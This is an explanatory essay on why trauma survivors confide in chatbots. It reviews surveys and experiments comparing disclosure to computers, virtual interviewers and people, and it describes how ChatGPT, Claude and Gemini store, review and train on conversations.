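# Perceived Non-Judgment in Chatbots: Disclosure and Risk for Trauma Survivors

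## Why do some trauma survivors tell a chatbot before they tell a person?

In psychiatry, trauma means exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. A person may experience the event, witness it, or learn that it happened to someone close to them. In everyday use, the word also covers bullying, neglect and emotional abuse. Most people who live through a traumatic event never develop a lasting disorder, but some develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual sorts PTSD symptoms into four groups. Intrusion includes unwanted memories, nightmares and flashbacks. Avoidance means keeping away from memories, feelings, people or places linked to the event, which brings short-term relief but helps the disorder persist. Negative changes in belief and mood include shame, self-blame and the conviction that nobody can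 be trusted. Heightened alertness includes poor sleep, irritability and being easily startled.

Disclosure means telling someone, or something, about a traumatic experience or its symptoms. PTSD makes disclosure harder. Someone who avoids a memory has to recall it to put it into words, and someone who believes an assault was her own fault has reason to expect a listener to think so too.

Some survivors now confide in chatbots. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built for any task. Purpose-built chatbots are designed for mental health care or survivor support, such as AinoAid, which is for people living with domestic violence. Research has concentrated on purpose-built chatbots. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence*, Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and partner or sexual violence,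 26 of which described the development of such a chatbot. They add that little is known about how people actually use chatbots in these situations.

The usual explanation for why some trauma survivors tell a chatbot first is perceived non-judgment, the user's belief that the chatbot is not evaluating them. This belief can make it easier to speak even if it is false.

### What telling a person can cost

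Researchers call a listener's response to a disclosure a social reaction. In 2000, Sarah Ullman, a psychologist who studies sexual assault, published the Social Reactions Questionnaire, a widely used measure of these responses. She classed emotional support and practical help as positive. The negative reactions are blaming the survivor, controlling her decisions, treating her differently, distracting her from the subject, and egocentric behaviour, where the listener's own feelings take over the conversation.

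In *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences in Person*, Peterson (2025) summarises research on reactions to disclosure. Negative reactions correlate with greater distress, more shame and a stronger sense of rejection, and they leave some survivors reluctant to tell anyone again. In some studies, survivors who received positive reactions had fewer PTSD symptoms, but in others researchers found no effect on distress. If that pattern is real, survivors have more to lose than to gain by telling a person, and staying silent is fairly reasonable. A listener who merely refrained from blame would then remove much of the risk, even without being good at comforting people.

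The evidence that blame harms survivors is correlational, because researchers cannot randomly assign survivors to a blaming friend or a kind one. Severe symptoms may lead a survivor to remember an ambiguous remark as hostile, or may draw more impatience from the people around her. The assault itself can also affect both how people respond to her and how distressed she is. Ullman and Henrietta Filipas found in 2001 that survivors of assaults by strangers, and those with more injuries, were more likely to go to formal services, and often met more negative responses there. Those survivors might well have been more distressed whatever anyone said to them. Studies that follow people over time help to establish whether the blame or the distress came first, but they do not rule out the assault as a cause of both. Blame probably does harm, but how much is far less certain.

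The division of reactions into positive and negative is also imprecise. Researchers classify reactions such as vowing revenge on the perpetrator, telling the survivor to move on, or trying to take charge of her decisions as negative, but some survivors find them helpful while others find them hurtful.

Between February 2020 and February 2022, Peterson's team interviewed 51 people who had experienced sexual violence since the age of 14 and asked how they wished others had reacted, or would react. Fourteen had told no one before, 20 had told people only in person, and 17 had told people both in person and online. Among the 37 who had told somebody, 81% had told a friend, 68% a family member and 41% a medical or mental health provider. Only five people had gone to the police.

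When they told someone in person, survivors who were interviewed wanted the listener to acknowledge what had happened and how hard it had been since. They wanted support that did not depend on what they decided to do next and, above all, to hear that it was not their fault. They did not want pity, unsolicited advice, or a listener who became overwhelmed. One woman found the most matter-of-fact responses most helpful, because a friend who broke down crying made her feel that she had caused the friend's pain. Another recalled a friend telling her that what she had described was technically rape, before she was ready to accept the word. Interviewees disagreed about listeners who responded by describing their own assault. Some felt less alone, while others thought it took attention away from the person who had found the courage to speak.

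"Online" in this study means social media, particularly the #MeToo movement. Survivors there welcomed other people's stories but disliked judgment and probing questions. Several wished that people had replied privately, even though the original post was public. A chatbot conversation has no visible audience, and the interviews contain no evidence about it. Still, the survivors' preferences may hint at why some people tell a chatbot first. A general assistant can say "it's not your fault" at any hour, without crying. It has no assault of its own to share, which would disappoint some of these interviewees and relieve others. Whether it avoids unrequested advice or unwelcome labels depends on the system and on what the user types.

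Peterson's analysis is evidence of the reactions people hope for when they disclose. It mixes wishes about real disclosures with wishes about imagined ones, and she did not measure whether the preferred reactions led to better recovery.

### What keeps survivors quiet

*Bridging the Gaps* (2026), a larger survey, gives some idea of how common these fears are. The National Sexual Violence Resource Center (NSVRC), a US organisation that supports work against sexual violence, commissioned the needs assessment from Laura Sinko and Kayleigh Izzo of Temple University, who collected 645 responses in the spring and summer of 2025. Of the respondents, 259 identified as survivors of sexual harm. Major barriers for survivors included stigma or shame (52%), fear of disclosure (51%) and cost (46%), and 51.6% had felt that their experience "wasn't serious enough" to seek help.

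Sinko and Izzo recruited through online research platforms and social media, so the sample is not representative of survivors in the United States, and NSVRC itself calls it too small for a comprehensive overview. It probably overrepresents people who are at ease online, and it may also overrepresent people who already talk about what happened, since 64% of the survivors had at some point sought professional support. People who have never told anyone are the hardest to reach with a survey invitation, and the barriers matter most for them. The percentages suggest that shame and fear are at least as common an obstacle as money in this group.

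The finding on seriousness suggests a reason for preferring a chatbot that has little to do with kindness. A survivor who rings a helpline or tells a friend is claiming that something happened to her and that it was bad enough to take up their time. She can ask a general assistant whether a certain situation would count as assault without claiming either, then read the answer and close the window. She may not think of this as disclosure.

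Survivors in the NSVRC survey also said they most wanted anonymity and round-the-clock availability from digital resources, though the question wasn't specifically about chatbots. Twelve of them later took part in focus groups, where one described a doctor's treatment of her as "ice cold" and another wished for someone who would "believe me without blaming".

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) provides direct evidence about motives from an analysis of Reddit posts and a survey of 202 people who had recent mental health problems. They turned to AI mostly because they feared burdening the people they loved, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control, and less because care was out of reach. The respondents were not selected as trauma survivors, and people do not always know their own reasons. But the fear of being a burden concerns the listener's welfare, so a survivor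 may hold back even from a friend who would not judge them.

The other source, *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, draws on interviews and focus groups with women in several European countries. They discussed a purpose-built chatbot for reporting abuse, finding information and storing evidence, and were mostly imagining what it would be like to use one. They expected it to judge them less than a person would, and they thought anonymity would make them more open. A Finnish participant explained that a family counselling clinic and a church deaconess both answer "Nonsense, try to get along", and she thought a bot would never respond like that.

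Her remark shows that perceived non-judgment is a comparison with people. She had a good deal of evidence about the clinic and the deaconess, but no particular evidence that a chatbot would be fair. On this view, survivors whom people have already let down would be the most drawn to a chatbot, and the attraction would weaken wherever people react better. None of the surveys tests this directly. Experiments that ask people the same sensitive questions through a machine and through a human come closer to testing whether believing they won't be judged changes what they say.

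Some survivors may also tell a chatbot first simply because they happened to be using one when the memory came up. Many people, and most teenagers, already use chatbots for homework, recipes and messages.

### How many survivors use chatbots

One figure for adult survivors comes from *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026), a post on the website of Our Wave, a US nonprofit that runs an online community for survivors of sexual harm. The post cites a nationwide survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors, in which at least one in four "were using AI chatbots to help process their experiences". This is almost certainly the NSVRC survey, because both totals match exactly and Laura Sinko, who ran the NSVRC survey, is also Our Wave's director of research.

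NSVRC's report never mentions AI or chatbots. It lists search engines, social media, healthcare referrals and friends as the ways people looked for support services. NSVRC's two-page summary of the focus groups doesn't mention AI either. An earlier post in the same series, Our Wave's *Intentional by Design* (2026), describes survivors using general AI systems to process their experiences but gives no number. Holden may have drawn on unpublished answers that Sinko's team collected, which would be legitimate, but outsiders could not then check how the question was worded.

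It is also unclear which group the quarter refers to. It is probably the 259 survivors, since only they have experiences of their own to process, and a quarter of them would be about 65 people. If Holden meant all 645 respondents, it would be about 161 people, including some who answered as friends of survivors or as members of the public. The total of 645 is also uncertain, because the four groups in NSVRC's breakdown add up to 612, and its percentages fit that total. The claim is plausible, but the figure currently can't be traced and comes from an unrepresentative sample.

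Figures for young people are better documented. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to fight child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Two thirds had used an AI chatbot or companion, and 78% of those had used ChatGPT. Of the whole sample, 21% had asked a chatbot for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them.

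Thorn also asked about what it calls online sexual interactions: receiving sexual messages or nude images, being asked for a nude, or being pressured to undress on camera. This category is broader than trauma, because some of these exchanges involve another teenager and cause no lasting harm, while others are abuse by an adult. In the sample, 27% reported at least one such interaction. Of those, 15% responded in part by telling a chatbot or asking one for guidance, compared with 7% of children who were bullied or made uncomfortable online.

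The 15% figure covers both telling a chatbot something and asking it something. A separate question, about where the child had turned for support, is closer to disclosure in the strict sense, and 9%, or about two dozen children, named a chatbot. All of them came from an opt-in panel and took part with a caregiver's consent, so children in the most restrictive or dangerous homes are probably missing. Among children with an online sexual interaction, 46% told a friend, a parent or another trusted adult, about three times the 15% who told or asked a chatbot.

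One in five children told nobody. Of these, 45% gave embarrassment and worry about being judged as a reason, up from 17% in 2020. Fewer than a hundred children answered that question, so the size of the rise is unreliable, but its direction is consistent with other evidence about shame. These findings do not establish that fear of judgment leads children to use chatbots. Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) suggests that chatbots may feel private and non-judgmental, but concedes that its survey does not directly show why young people use them.

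Researchers at Australia's Adelaide University surveyed almost 2,000 people aged 16 to 18 in early 2026. Among those who had experienced online sexual abuse, 18.7% had told an AI about it, while 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). This is probably the best single estimate available for any group of victims, because it measures disclosure and not just chatbot use. However, the comparison is narrower than the headline suggests, because the 13.2% excludes disclosures to friends and parents, the people young victims usually tell.

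Other surveys use a looser measure, the use of chatbots for mental health support, but they allow a comparison between people with and without experience of violence. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales. Its report *AI and Teenagers* found that 38% of victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for such support, compared with 23% of teenagers with no such experience. Among those who had committed serious violence, the figure was 44%. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) reported a similar pattern in a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health. The heaviest and most emotionally involved users, who made up 9% of young people who use AI, included many who had been through bullying or violence at home. Victims may need more help of every kind.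 Around nine in ten teenagers affected by serious violence in the Youth Endowment Fund survey had gone online for advice or support, so their use of chatbots does not by itself show that they prefer machines to people.

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites figures of 24% and 35% in two American samples of about 1,800 people each, 47% in a sample of 393, and 49% among 499 Americans with a past or present mental health condition. An earlier survey, of American students in early 2024, found 5%. Some of this variation must reflect growth over time, and some must reflect differences in recruitment and in what each team counted as support. None of these studies reports on trauma survivors separately, and people can use a chatbot for support without disclosing trauma, for example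 by asking about insomnia for months without mentioning the assault that caused it.

These figures do not show whether survivors told a chatbot before they told a person. A teenager in the Australian study who told an AI may already have told her sister. Scattered signs suggest that the chatbot sometimes comes first. eWEEK's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) describes callers to British support services who say that ChatGPT referred them. The domestic violence survivors whom the AinoAid researchers interviewed for *From needs assessment to usability testing* also saw a chatbot as most useful at the start, when a person does not yet know what kind of help to look for or where to find it. However, very few of them had ever used one, and they still said they preferred to deal with a person.

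## Do people disclose more to a machine than to a person?

Psychiatrists began letting computers interview patients in the 1960s. Patients read questions at a terminal and typed their answers. Suicide was an early subject because patients often hide suicidal thoughts from their doctors. In 1973 a team at the University of Wisconsin described a program that interviewed 22 suicidal patients and estimated whether each would attempt suicide. The patients preferred the program to talking to a physician. In a separate retrospective study, it predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians did.

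Ten years later, John Greist, the psychiatrist who led that team, reviewed the field with Klein and colleagues in *Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health* (1983). They reported that patients often preferred giving information to a computer, particularly on sensitive subjects, and that most gave it far more complete information than clinicians obtained. Some programs let patients delete the whole interview at the end, which they could not do after talking to a doctor. The reviewers built such programs themselves and were urging their colleagues to adopt them.

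Studies of people in hospital after harming themselves had similar results. Petrie and Abell (1994), in *Responses of Parasuicides to a Computerized Interview*, found that 52.3% of 150 patients preferred the computer and 17.4% preferred a doctor. The preference was stronger among the patients with the most to disclose, those with low self-esteem, more suicidal thoughts and more hopelessness. Levine, Ancil and Roberts, in *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, had a computer and then a psychiatrist interview 102 patients, and the computer predicted suicidality better.

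None of this shows that patients told the computer more. A patient may prefer a computer and still tell it only what he would have told a doctor. Prediction also depends on how someone weighs the answers, and Greist and colleagues note in the same review that mathematical predictions had almost always beaten clinical ones. In the study by Levine's team, the patient's personality influenced the psychiatrist's view of the illness, which could make a prediction less accurate even if the patient had been completely frank. In a 1974 comparison, a program of this kind was better than experienced clinicians at identifying people who attempted suicide but slightly worse at identifying those who did not. That could happen if the program simply rated more people as at risk.

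### Paper forms and live interviewers

A direct test asks comparable people the same questions, some on a computer and some not, and compares how much they disclose. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 such experiments from 1969 to 1994. It measured each effect as d, the difference in average disclosure between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Overall, people disclosed more on the computer, with a d of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 63% of people in the comparison condition did. Results varied between experiments much more than chance would produce, and removing six outlying studies lowered the average d to 0.21.

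The average effect matters less than what the computer was compared with. People disclosed more to a computer than to a live interviewer (d = 0.62), with the average person at a computer disclosing more than about 73% of those who faced an interviewer. The difference between a computer and a paper form was smaller (d = 0.20). Much of the apparent effect of computers therefore comes from removing the interviewer, which a paper form also does.

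The computer's advantage was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted the result for patients, reasoning that people whose lives depend on other people's decisions have more to fear from what they reveal. The same reasoning would apply to a survivor talking to a doctor or a police officer. Weisband and Kiesler concede that patients may differ in other ways, such as knowing less about computers.

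Later meta-analyses have mostly compared computers with paper, and their results differ. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 effect sizes from surveys covering 125,672 people. Respondents admitted to more socially undesirable behaviour, such as illegal drug use, on a computer than on paper. The difference was greatest for the most sensitive behaviours and for people who answered individually. Gnambs and Kaspar also summarise a 2007 review by Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan, which found only a small and generally non-significant advantage for computers over paper, based on just ten samples. Tourangeau and Yan found a clearer effect from removing the interviewer. Across seven studies, people who filled in the questions themselves reported a median of 1.3 times as much illicit drug use as people who answered an interviewer.

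The computer's advantage over paper seems to disappear when people report symptoms rather than behaviour. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* reports an overall difference of 0.01 between the two formats. That estimate covers personality scales, measures of social desirability (the tendency to give answers that make one look good) and 96 comparisons on scales of mental health problems, with 16,034 participants. The results for behaviour and symptoms could both be right, because admitting to a crime on paper leaves a record that someone in the room might read, while a tick beside "trouble sleeping" reveals little in either format. Trauma symptoms probably fall between these two examples in sensitivity, and I would not expect people to report many more of them on a computer than on paper.

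The computer's advantage also shrank over time. In Weisband and Kiesler's data, the effect size was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and significantly lower in those from 1992 to 1994. They had expected a decline because they thought people would grow warier as they learned what computers could do with their answers. But the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew more about computers, than among other adults. Another possible explanation is that early programs often stopped people from going back to change an answer, so people couldn't delete disclosures they regretted. Whatever the reason, figures from the 1970s are a poor guide to how people who grew up with chatbots will disclose.

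### Presence, observation and rapport

Replacing an interviewer with a form changes several things at once. There is no longer a person in the room, the respondent no longer believes that someone is taking in the answers as she gives them, and the encouragement a good interviewer provides disappears too. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper from 2014, separated these ingredients. They called them "mere presence", "mere belief" and rapport, the sense of being in tune with the other party. The first two tend to make people hold back, while rapport tends to make them say more. Ways of asking questions combine them differently:

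| How the questions are asked | Person in the room | Belief that someone is observing the answers | Rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Face-to-face interview with written answers sealed in an envelope | Yes | Not at the time | Yes |
| Paper or computer form, completed alone | No | No | Little or none |
| Virtual interviewer, described as run by a person | No | Yes | Some |
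| Virtual interviewer, described as automated | No | No | Some |

Ellie, the virtual interviewer in this experiment, was an animated character that asked scripted questions aloud and showed signs of listening, such as nodding, smiling and saying things like "I'm sorry to hear that". Ellie began with small talk about where the participant came from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with cheerful questions such as what the participant was most proud of.

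Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, a classified advertising site, to talk with the same virtual character. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character, and others that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose what it said. They told both groups that they would be anonymous and alone in the room. Regardless of what participants were told, the character was automatic in some sessions and controlled by a hidden operator in others. Presence and rapport stayed roughly constant, so a difference between the two groups should come from what they believed about the character.

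The main result comes from 134 people, after many exclusions. The researchers excluded 21 sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed, and everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the character. That left 154 people, 77 in each group. They then discarded nine sessions because the automatic system failed, and 11 participants had not completed the questionnaire on fear. Excluding people who did not believe what they were told makes sense if the aim is to study belief, but it weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias. Someone who is told that a stranger is watching but concludes that it is a computer may be unusually relaxed, so removing such people from the "human" group would make that group look more fearful.

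After the interview, participants rated how afraid they had been of the interviewer's judgment. Those who believed a computer ran the interviewer averaged 16.54 on this scale of fear of negative evaluation, against 18.61 for those who believed a human operator did. They also scored lower on impression management, or deliberately trying to look good to others, at 56.29 against 59.76. Self-deception, or sincerely holding an overly flattering view of oneself, did not differ significantly. This pattern would fit a belief that changed how much people minded an audience but not how they saw themselves. Whether a human operator was actually listening made no significant difference to fear or impression management, so the belief that a computer ran the interviewer had its effect even when it was false.

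The size of the effect on fear needs correcting. The paper prints d = 0.75, but its own test statistic, F(1,130) = 4.90, implies a much smaller number. With two groups of similar size, t is the square root of F, and d is approximately 2t divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom:

t = √4.90 ≈ 2.21

d ≈ (2 × 2.21) / √130 ≈ 0.39

The printed means and standard errors give nearly the same answer. The formula also reproduces the paper's values of 0.30 and 0.52 for two results on how usable people found the system, so 0.75 is probably an error. The 95% confidence interval around 0.39 runs from about 0.05 to 0.73, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to fairly large. For impression management, the printed d is 0.37 and the formula gives 0.33. That result is right at the usual threshold for significance.

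The "human" group in this experiment also had an unappealing listener, a stranger who watched them on a screen next door and pressed buttons while they talked about themselves. One participant complained about the people listening in and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A survivor choosing between a chatbot and her sister, by contrast, knows her sister and may have good reason to trust her. The experiment is strong evidence that a hidden observer inhibits people, but much weaker evidence that people disclose more to a machine than to a sympathetic person.

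Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that the conference paper has no direct measure of how much anyone disclosed. A journal version of the same experiment also used the video recordings. Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, an account from the researchers' own university, reports that people who thought only a computer was present showed more intense expressions of sadness. Some questions invited sadness, such as one about a memory the participant would like to erase. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* adds that people who thought only a computer was present disclosed more openly. These measures matter because they do not depend on participants' own reports of how they felt, but they come from the same recruits, so they are not a second experiment.

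An earlier study did count disclosures, and it suggests that the effect doesn't hold for everyone. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch (2010) had 108 people answer ten personal questions, including what they felt most guilty about. The interviewer appeared as a real person on video, as a person on video blurred to an outline, or as an animated character. Two coders counted the disclosures and rated their intimacy. Socially anxious people disclosed more, and more intimately, to the character than to a real person on video. Less anxious people showed no such difference.

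All the participants who met the character believed that another person controlled it, so the absence of a human audience cannot explain the anxious participants' behavior. They also believed that this person saw them only as a character, and hiding their faces may have helped. A typed conversation with a chatbot also hides the user's face. Many survivors fear judgment intensely and may resemble the anxious participants more than the others, but Kang and Gratch did not study trauma.

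### Soldiers reporting PTSD symptoms

After a deployment, US service members complete the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which asks about PTSD symptoms and goes into their military health record. Many worry they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they report symptoms. In 2011, Christopher Warner and colleagues reported that soldiers who filled in the form anonymously after a combat deployment disclosed two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed, and expressed more interest in getting care.

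Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, point out a weakness in that comparison. Warner's team compared the average for the soldiers who volunteered for the anonymous version, 1,712 out of 3,502, with the average for the larger official sample. They did not compare each soldier's anonymous and official answers. Soldiers with more symptoms may have been more willing to volunteer, which would explain some of the gap even if soldiers were equally honest on both versions.

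In their first study, Lucas and colleagues compared the same people's answers to three questions about intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened alertness. They recruited 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had returned from a year in Afghanistan, and analysed 24 after technical failures. The soldiers had already answered the questions on an official form. They answered them again on an anonymous computer form and then in conversation with a virtual interviewer. Out of three possible symptoms, they reported an average of 0.25 on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous form and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. They reported significantly more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form, while the two forms did not differ significantly.

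Lucas and colleagues credit rapport for the difference, since the anonymous form and the interview both kept answers out of the military record. But the questions differed. The official form asked whether soldiers had been "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled" in the past month because of a frightening, horrible or upsetting experience. The virtual interviewer asked whether they had recently felt jumpy or easily startled. Plenty of people with no disorder could answer yes to the interviewer's question.

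The second study removed this problem by using the interviewer's wording on the anonymous form. Of 132 service members and veterans, 126 completed both the form and the interview. They reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the form and 1.21 to the interviewer, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). That is about one extra symptom for every six people, far less than in the first study, so some of the first study's gain probably came from the easier questions.

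The difference was concentrated among people with milder symptoms. Lucas and colleagues split the sample at the median score on the PTSD Checklist, a standard questionnaire. Those below the median reported 0.17 symptoms on the form and 0.53 to the interviewer, a highly significant difference. Those above it reported nearly the same number on both, 1.95 and 1.92. The interviewer may have reached people who play down their symptoms on questionnaires, which would be valuable because ordinary screening misses them.

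Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people are measured again. The checklist and the anonymous form are both questionnaires from the same session, so a group chosen for low scores on one will tend to score low on the other, partly by chance. That group would then probably score higher on a different kind of measurement even if nobody had become more candid. The same effect would lower the high group's scores and could hide a real increase in disclosure.

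Two other problems affect both studies. First, everyone completed the anonymous form before meeting the virtual interviewer, so the form may have prompted them to think of symptoms they then mentioned aloud. Second, participants chose yes or no on the computer, whereas in the interview they talked and two coders decided whether what they said counted as a symptom. A soldier who would tick "no" to avoidance might describe always leaving gatherings early, which the coders could reasonably score as "yes". The coders agreed with each other every time, but their consistent scores could still differ from the answers participants would have ticked themselves.

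Neither study included a human interviewer, so the results compare what people tell a talking character with what they report on a form. They don't show whether people would have told a sympathetic nurse asking the same questions less, as much or more. The soldiers knew that the researchers were recording the interview on video, which made it less anonymous in practice than the form, yet they told the character at least as much. Their willingness to disclose seemed to depend on nobody watching at that moment.

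### From scripted interviewers to language models

General assistants differ from Ellie in ways that could increase or reduce disclosure. Most conversations with them are in text, with no face or nodding, which may make people more open. Kang and Gratch cite research in which people talking through a computer disclosed more over a text-based interface than over one with a face. Gratch and colleagues mention a dissertation on long-term health tracking in which Laura Vardoulakis found that, over time, people described themselves more flatteringly to a virtual human and less flatteringly to a text-based system. People may eventually want to impress a character designed to build rapport. A single laboratory session would not reveal this change, which could matter for survivors because they may talk to the same assistant for months.

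The other large difference is who raises the subject. Ellie asked everyone about symptoms, but a general assistant usually responds to whatever the user types, so how much users disclose depends heavily on whether it asks. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much models can vary in this. The study trained a version of one of Google's Gemini models on simulated psychiatric interviews. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 120 text conversations, half with the original model and half with the trained version. Both had the same detailed instructions to take a history and build rapport. The original finished after a median of 8 turns, and the trained version after a median of 60.

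The psychiatrists had to hold back important facts until the model had established rapport and asked the right questions. Independent psychiatrists who read the transcripts rated the trained version higher overall in 46 of 60 matched pairs, with some of the biggest gains in taking the patient's history. The trained version still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of computer-simulated interviews. A patient who is willing to mention an assault may never do so if the model does not ask.

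This is evidence about interviewing skill. The "patients" had nothing to be ashamed of and followed rules about when to reveal things, so their behaviour cannot show whether real patients would confide more readily in a language model than in a psychiatrist. The Australian survey included real victims of online sexual abuse who told an AI about it, but it cannot show what the same teenagers would have told a person who asked them kindly.

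The older experiments randomly assigned people to a machine or a person, whereas survivors choose. Those who choose a chatbot because they fear judgment may also gain the most from it, so the average effects could understate the difference in disclosure for people who confide in chatbots. The averages could also overstate it, because participants had reason to think their answers would stay with a research team, while chatbot users may worry about who might see their conversations.

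### Willingness, amount and accuracy

The best evidence is about willingness to disclose. People are less afraid of judgment and less concerned with looking good when they believe no human is observing them, and random assignment suggests that this belief causes the difference. The effect is modest, and its size is uncertain because so many participants dropped out of the key experiment. The hospital studies offer some support, since patients with more suicidal thoughts were especially likely to prefer the computer.

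Whether people disclose more to a machine depends on the alternative. People report more sensitive information on a computer than to a live interviewer, and the difference was fairly large in studies up to the mid-1990s. They report a little more illicit behaviour on a computer than on a paper form, but perhaps no more symptoms. People may disclose more to a talking character than on an anonymous form, particularly if their symptoms are mild, although the military studies cannot rule out more ordinary explanations. The human interviewers in most of these experiments were strangers, so the results provide little evidence about what survivors would tell a friend or a therapist they have known for a year.

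The evidence is weakest on accuracy. Researchers usually treat a higher count as a more honest one, assuming that people under-report whatever embarrasses them. There is good reason to believe this for some behaviours. Gnambs and Kaspar cite research in which surveys put smoking rates up to 9 percentage points lower than biological tests did, but no such test can confirm a nightmare or a flashback. Lucas and colleagues report no long diagnostic interview with a trained clinician, which would have been a reasonable check on the soldiers' answers, so some of the additional symptoms may have been ordinary jumpiness that the coders counted. Nobody in these experiments checked an account of a traumatic event against an independent record either. The research therefore does not show that people remember or describe trauma more accurately when talking to a machine, although a survivor may well tell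 a chatbot something true that she has told nobody else.

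## Is it true that no one is watching and no one is judging?

Participants who relaxed with Ellie believed that nobody was listening and that nobody would think less of them. When the first belief was false, it had few consequences, because the participants were anonymous and went home after one session. Someone who types the same confession into ChatGPT may believe the same two things, but ChatGPT is a commercial product that stores what she writes.

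| | Virtual interviewer in the laboratory | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Scripted questions, the same for everyone | Whatever the user raises, often with a request for advice |
| Length | One session | Any number of conversations, sometimes over months |
| Ending | Cheerful questions, planned in advance | None planned |
| Identity | Anonymous volunteer | Usually an account with a name and contact details |
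| Record | Held by a research team for a study | Held by a company for several purposes, on terms it can change |

The last questions from Ellie, the virtual interviewer, led people back to something pleasant, whereas a survivor using an assistant at two in the morning may stop at the worst part. The larger difference for privacy is how the record may be used. The soldiers who talked to Ellie had agreed to one study with one purpose, but a chatbot company may use a conversation to answer the user, improve its models, enforce its rules and comply with a court order.

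### What happens to a message

The company first stores the message, for a length of time that depends on the product and the user's settings. The main sources for the table below are OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). They cover personal accounts, and business accounts have different terms.

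| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Kept until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that human reviewers have seen remain for up to 3 years |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | Not used for training | 72 hours; not used for training |
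| Use in training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the user allows it; de-identified copies may remain for up to 5 years | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |

For most conversations, deletion does roughly what a user would expect, but the exceptions could cause trouble for a survivor. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the conversation, so a woman who deletes a chat about her husband may leave the photograph of her bruises in her account. ChatGPT also carries some details, which OpenAI calls Memories, from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI lists deleting these as a separate step from deleting conversations. A user who does not do both might see the assault mentioned in an answer about something else, possibly while another person is looking at the screen.

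Training creates a different risk, because a model can memorise fragments of the text it learns from and reproduce them for a stranger. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) raises this danger for intimate health information. The chance of this happening to any one conversation is probably small, but it cannot be undone. When a user withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using her chats for future training but does not remove them from models it has already trained.

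Software also checks conversations for signs of rule-breaking or danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists that scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context. OpenAI sensibly includes this step because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the person meant. A classifier could plausibly flag a survivor's account of childhood sexual abuse because it describes a sexual act with a child, or a survivor's revenge fantasy because it describes a killing. A stranger would then read the conversation because of its most painful details. How often this happens to survivors is unknown.

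Human reviewers also read a subset of Gemini chats to judge and improve the answers, and Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Turning off Keep Activity stops this kind of review for future chats unless the user sends feedback, but Google may still have people read chats to protect users and the public. Anthropic's default is stricter, since its employees cannot open a conversation unless the user has shared it as feedback or Anthropic needs to enforce its usage policy. For chats that users allow it to train on, Anthropic promises in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* to separate the text from the user's email address and other account identifiers before anyone reviews it.

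Google makes a similar promise about chats it sends to outside contractors. These measures help, but they protect someone asking about tax better than someone telling a life story. A paragraph that mentions a stepfather, his job and the name of the village can identify the writer even without her email address.

The feedback button deserves more attention because pressing it can let people read a survivor's chats. Suppose an assistant suggests to a survivor that she should have left sooner, and she presses the thumbs-down because she feels judged. On Claude, this gives Anthropic data that it keeps for five years. On Gemini, even with Keep Activity off, her feedback can include the last 24 hours of her chats, which trained staff may review and Google may keep for up to three years.

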